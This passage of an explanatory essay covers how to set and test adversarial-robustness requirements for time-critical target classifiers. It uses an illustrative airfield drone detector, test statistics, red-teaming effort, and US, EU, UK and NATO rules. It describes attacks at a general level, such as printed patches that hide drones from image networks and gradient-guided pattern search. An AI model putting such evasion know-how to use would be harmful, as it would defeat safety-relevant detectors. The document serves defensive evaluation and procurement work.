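$$A_D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\,\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i(a) = y_i \ \text{and}\ t_i(a) \le D\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks in the test, $\hat{y}_i(a)$ is the system's answer to input $i$ under attack $a$, and $t_i(a)$ is the time it took. The bracket is 1 if the answer matches the true class $y_i$ and meets the deadline $D$, and 0 otherwise. Because of the minimum, an input counts only if the system classifies it correctly and on time under every attack in the test.

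The total $N$ has to include objects the detector missed and frames the system dropped. The TrackShield defence would have passed a test of timing alone, but it met its deadlines partly by tracking very few objects. Testers also need to measure accuracy and time in the same run, or a supplier could switch on a slow defence for the accuracy test and switch it off for the timing test.

If the fallback works, an abstention does less harm than a confident mistake, though it is still not a correct answer. A useful test report gives the share of cases the system classified correctly and on time, the share it handed to the fallback on time, and the share that remains. This last group contains the silent failures, where the system is wrong, is late or misses the object, and nothing else takes over.

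### An example for an airfield

The table sets out a complete requirement for a civilian system that watches for drones from a mast. All its numbers are illustrative. The unit of counting is the approach, meaning one flight by one drone towards the airfield, however many frames the drone appears in.

| Part | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions | One camera at 30 frames a second, in daylight with at least 2 km visibility. Objects span at least 16 pixels, with up to 20 in view. Tests use the final computer in its housing at 40°C. |
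| Threat model | The attacker knows the networks and defences completely and wants to hide a drone or delay the alert. They can change the drone's surface and place printed panels in view, but cannot reach the camera, cable or computer. |
| Budget | Patterns cover up to 30% of the drone's visible surface, in any colours. Up to two panels of one square metre stand at least 50 metres from the camera. |
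| Attacked drones | The system gives a correct alert within 1 second in at least 80% of approaches. At most 5% end in silent failure. Pass marks in 300 approaches: at most 48 without a correct alert on time, of which at most 8 are silent failures. |
| Unaltered drones | The system gives a correct alert within 1 second in at least 98% of approaches. Pass mark: at most 1 failure in 300. |
| Birds | The system calls at most 1% of passing birds drones. Pass mark: none in 300 passes. |
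| Latency under attack | The 99th-percentile time from the end of the exposure to the output is at most 33 ms. |
| Abstention | The system abstains on at most 5% of passing birds (pass mark: 8 in 300) and on at most 15% of attacked drones (pass mark: 34 in 300). |
| Fallback | After an abstention or three late frames in a row, the system points a radar at the object and warns the control tower within 0.1 seconds. It does so in all of 300 forced trials, at up to 10 a minute. |

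An airfield would derive its own numbers from its layout and traffic. With 500 bird passes a day, for example, a 1% false-alarm rate means five false alarms a day, which the tower might not accept. With a 1-second deadline, a drone moving at 20 metres per second could fly up to 20 metres before the alert.

A system can exceed the per-frame limit on a few frames during an approach and still meet the 1-second alert deadline, but if it falls further behind with every frame, it will eventually miss that deadline too.

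### How many tests are enough?

If a system fails on a share $p$ of inputs, it passes $n$ independent tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that still fits a perfect record at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

No failures in 300 tests therefore supports a claim that the failure rate is at most 1%. Supporting a claim of at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. The pass marks in the table follow the same reasoning but allow some failures. A system that gave a correct alert on time in only 80% of attacked approaches would have less than a 5% chance of failing 48 or fewer of 300 tests.

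Requiring a perfect record is harsh on the supplier. To have a 95% chance of passing 300 bird tests without an error, a system needs a true error rate of about 0.017%, almost sixty times better than the 1% the buyer wants. Allowing up to five errors in about 1,050 tests supports the same 1% claim, and a system with a true error rate of 0.25% would usually pass. When tests are cheap, as they are with recorded birds, the longer test is better because it passes more of the good systems without making it easier for bad ones to pass.

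The tests also have to be independent. Ten one-second flights produce 300 frames in total, but if each flight succeeds or fails as a whole, the tester has only ten results. Ten successes in a row support only the claim that the failure rate is at most 26%. For the same reason, 300 flights on one calm afternoon do not show how the system would perform across a year of weather.

### Why the rule fails against an attacker who searches

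The $3/n$ rule applies when future inputs come from the same mix as the tests, but an attacker chooses the input. Suppose one printed pattern in 10,000 hides a drone. A tester who tries 300 patterns at random has a 97% chance of finding none, and may report a failure rate of at most 1%. An attacker with a copy of the network can try 30,000 patterns on a computer, with a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker can then use that pattern on every flight and succeed each time, even though the tester calculated the 1% limit correctly. Using the network's gradients makes the search much faster than random trials.

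Separating the search for an attack from the measurement of its success solves part of this problem. At the airfield, a red team (people who attack the system on the buyer's behalf) would first look for the strongest pattern it can find, and 300 new flights would then be used to measure how often that pattern works. New flights are needed because the best of many patterns in the trial flights may have scored well partly by luck. The result applies only to that pattern in those conditions, and a pattern the red team did not find could work more often.

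A certificate can cover every attack within its stated limits, so testers need to sample only inputs, not attacks. But the available certificates don't cover a pattern on 30% of a drone, so the airfield has to rely on its red team's skill at finding attacks.

### What the official rules demand

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires testing to give sufficient confidence that weapons work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Military departments must also design any AI in these weapons to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its operators intended, it must end the engagement or ask an operator before continuing.

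The directive contains no numerical threshold, though it makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Tests must confirm that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", so a project with weak requirements can pass easily. The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, such as the airfield's detector.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that relays the Washington Post, reported that the Pentagon was still revising the directive after talks in Geneva that September. At those talks, the United States and Russia got a requirement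 for predictable and safe operation removed from a draft United Nations text on autonomous weapons.

Senator Ruben Gallego described the existing directive as a safeguard against adversarial manipulation, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter how the department would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing.

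European Union law takes a similar approach for civilian systems. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes. Providers must declare the accuracy of these systems, but the article sets no minimum. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Act excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. An airport's drone detector could therefore fall under the Act if it counts as high-risk, but the same product built only for an army would not.

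The principles in the British defence ministry's 2022 policy require AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure, and the ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI turns the policy into duties for project teams. NATO's principles call for systems to be tested within well-defined uses throughout their lives. Neither set of principles specifies how well a system must perform under adversarial attack.

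Technical documents give more guidance on how to test robustness than on how much to require. The American standards agency NIST published an edition of its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning in March 2025. It is a good checklist for a threat model because it classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and covers attacks on availability as well as accuracy. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029 describes ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) is an overview, and Part 2 (2023) deals with formal proofs. Both leave the user to decide what level of robustness is acceptable.

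Aviation regulators set numerical safety targets, but for aircraft systems as a whole. For large passenger aircraft, European and American guidance puts the acceptable probability of a catastrophic failure condition at about one in a billion per flight hour. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this through testing alone would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Engineers instead combine tests with analysis, redundancy and controls on how they develop the software. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European aviation regulator asks developers to define the operating conditions and check the trained model's stability and robustness, but it doesn't set one robust accuracy figure for all uses.

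### Can testers find the failures that matter?

The quality of a red-team test depends on how hard the team tries, so the requirement should specify the effort. For the airfield, it might allow thirty working days, a stated amount of computing time, and access to the networks, the defences and their source code. The team should design adaptive attacks against the defence and plot the lowest accuracy it has caused against the effort spent. If accuracy is still falling on the last day, thirty days were too few. A flat curve is more reassuring, but the team may only have run out of ideas.

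Simple checks can expose a weak attack. Accuracy should keep falling as the attack budget grows, and should reach almost zero when the attacker may change the whole image. If it does not, the attack is probably failing for a technical reason such as gradient masking.

Attacking every frame of a long recording takes a lot of computing, so *DDSA* (Hu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proposes attacking only the critical ones. The program scores each frame by how important the predicted class is, how confident the network is, and how stable its prediction is when parts of the network are randomly switched off. It attacks frames that score above a threshold and changes only the pixels that most influence the prediction. In simulations with ResNet-18 on standard image sets, this cut computing time by 80 to 97%.

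Limiting the attack to fewer pixels weakened it only a little. When 60-step PGD could change only the most influential 40% of pixels, its success rate fell from 99.87% to 98.64% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.11% to 83.11% on pictures of clothing. Skipping frames is riskier, because the program uses the predicted class to decide which frames to test. If the network misclassifies a person as a bush, the frame gets a low priority and the test skips it. The priority score also favours frames with confident predictions, although uncertain predictions are usually easier for an attack to change.

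Hu and colleagues also scored the methods, deducting 0.3 points for every attack on a non-critical image. Exhaustive testing was bound to lose points this way, so the scores do not show that the skipped frames were safe.

Selective testing also limits which frames the statistical bound covers. If the program selects 20% of frames and the system passes 300 independent tests on them, the 1% bound applies only to that 20%. Testers could choose critical frames by their true labels, which they know for recorded data, and add a random sample of the rest.

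Retraining a classifier can fix one weakness and open another, and the new version can have the same robust accuracy as the old one but fail on different inputs. The U.S. Department of Defense directive requires further tests of any changes made after initial operational testing, to check that critical safety features have not got worse. An autonomous weapon that has passed senior review needs another if its algorithms, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. A change by the adversary can therefore trigger a new review even if the software has not changed.

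The directive also requires tests of whether engineers can rapidly reprogram a system on new data, which is hard to reconcile with extensive flight testing. If a new paint pattern appears and engineers retrain the classifier within days, they may not have time for 300 new flights. Reusing the old flights is quick, but engineers who have seen the results may tune the network to those flights. One option is to run automated tests on recorded and simulated data for every update, and save new flights for changes that noticeably alter the network's behaviour.

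Lopez Pellicer and colleagues, at Lancaster University, combine their four criteria for defences into one score. Each defence gets up to 1 point for real-time response $R$, adaptability $A$, interpretability $I$ and efficiency $E$:

$$\text{score} = 5 \times \frac{R + A + I + E}{4},$$

rounded to the nearest half. They applied it to 30 defences, using the published findings and their own expert judgement.

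Measured robust accuracy is not one of the four criteria, so a defence could score 5 and still fail against a strong attack. Averaging can also hide a fatal weakness, since a defence that cannot run in real time at all can still get 3.75 before rounding. PatchCleanser took 83 to 461 ms per image in the earlier tests but scores 4.5, which is possible under the formula only if it received at least half marks for real-time response. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues recommend that future papers report running time, memory use and accuracy on standard data and attacks.

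### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case judgement?

Setting a threshold before testing makes a bad result harder to excuse. Without one, officials who have spent years on a project must decide whether 74% is good enough after seeing the result. A recent American audit suggests that broad principles may not be enough. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

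Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But staffing also limits how much careful judgement the department can exercise. The division that helps teach these principles had authority to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

A single threshold for every system would cause its own problems. Suppliers would train against the official attack and might neglect others. The same failure rate also carries different risks in different places. If 5% of attacked approaches end in silent failure, an airfield that faces two such approaches a year can expect one silent failure in ten years, while one that faces fifty a year can expect 25 in the same period. The directive's definition of failure also calls for judgement, because the department wants to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting its objectives, which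 a weapon that never fires would not do.

Aviation combines the two approaches by tying the permitted probability of a failure to its severity. A buyer of target classifiers could similarly use judgement to set binding numbers for each use before testing starts. If the results fall short, the buyer could still accept the system, but would have to record who changed the number and why.

The American directive includes part of this arrangement. Before an autonomous weapon enters formal development, three senior officials must check that the planned tests are demanding enough for the possible consequences of a failure. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against time-critical attacks are exempt from the review, even though they have some of the shortest deadlines. They still have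 to pass testing.
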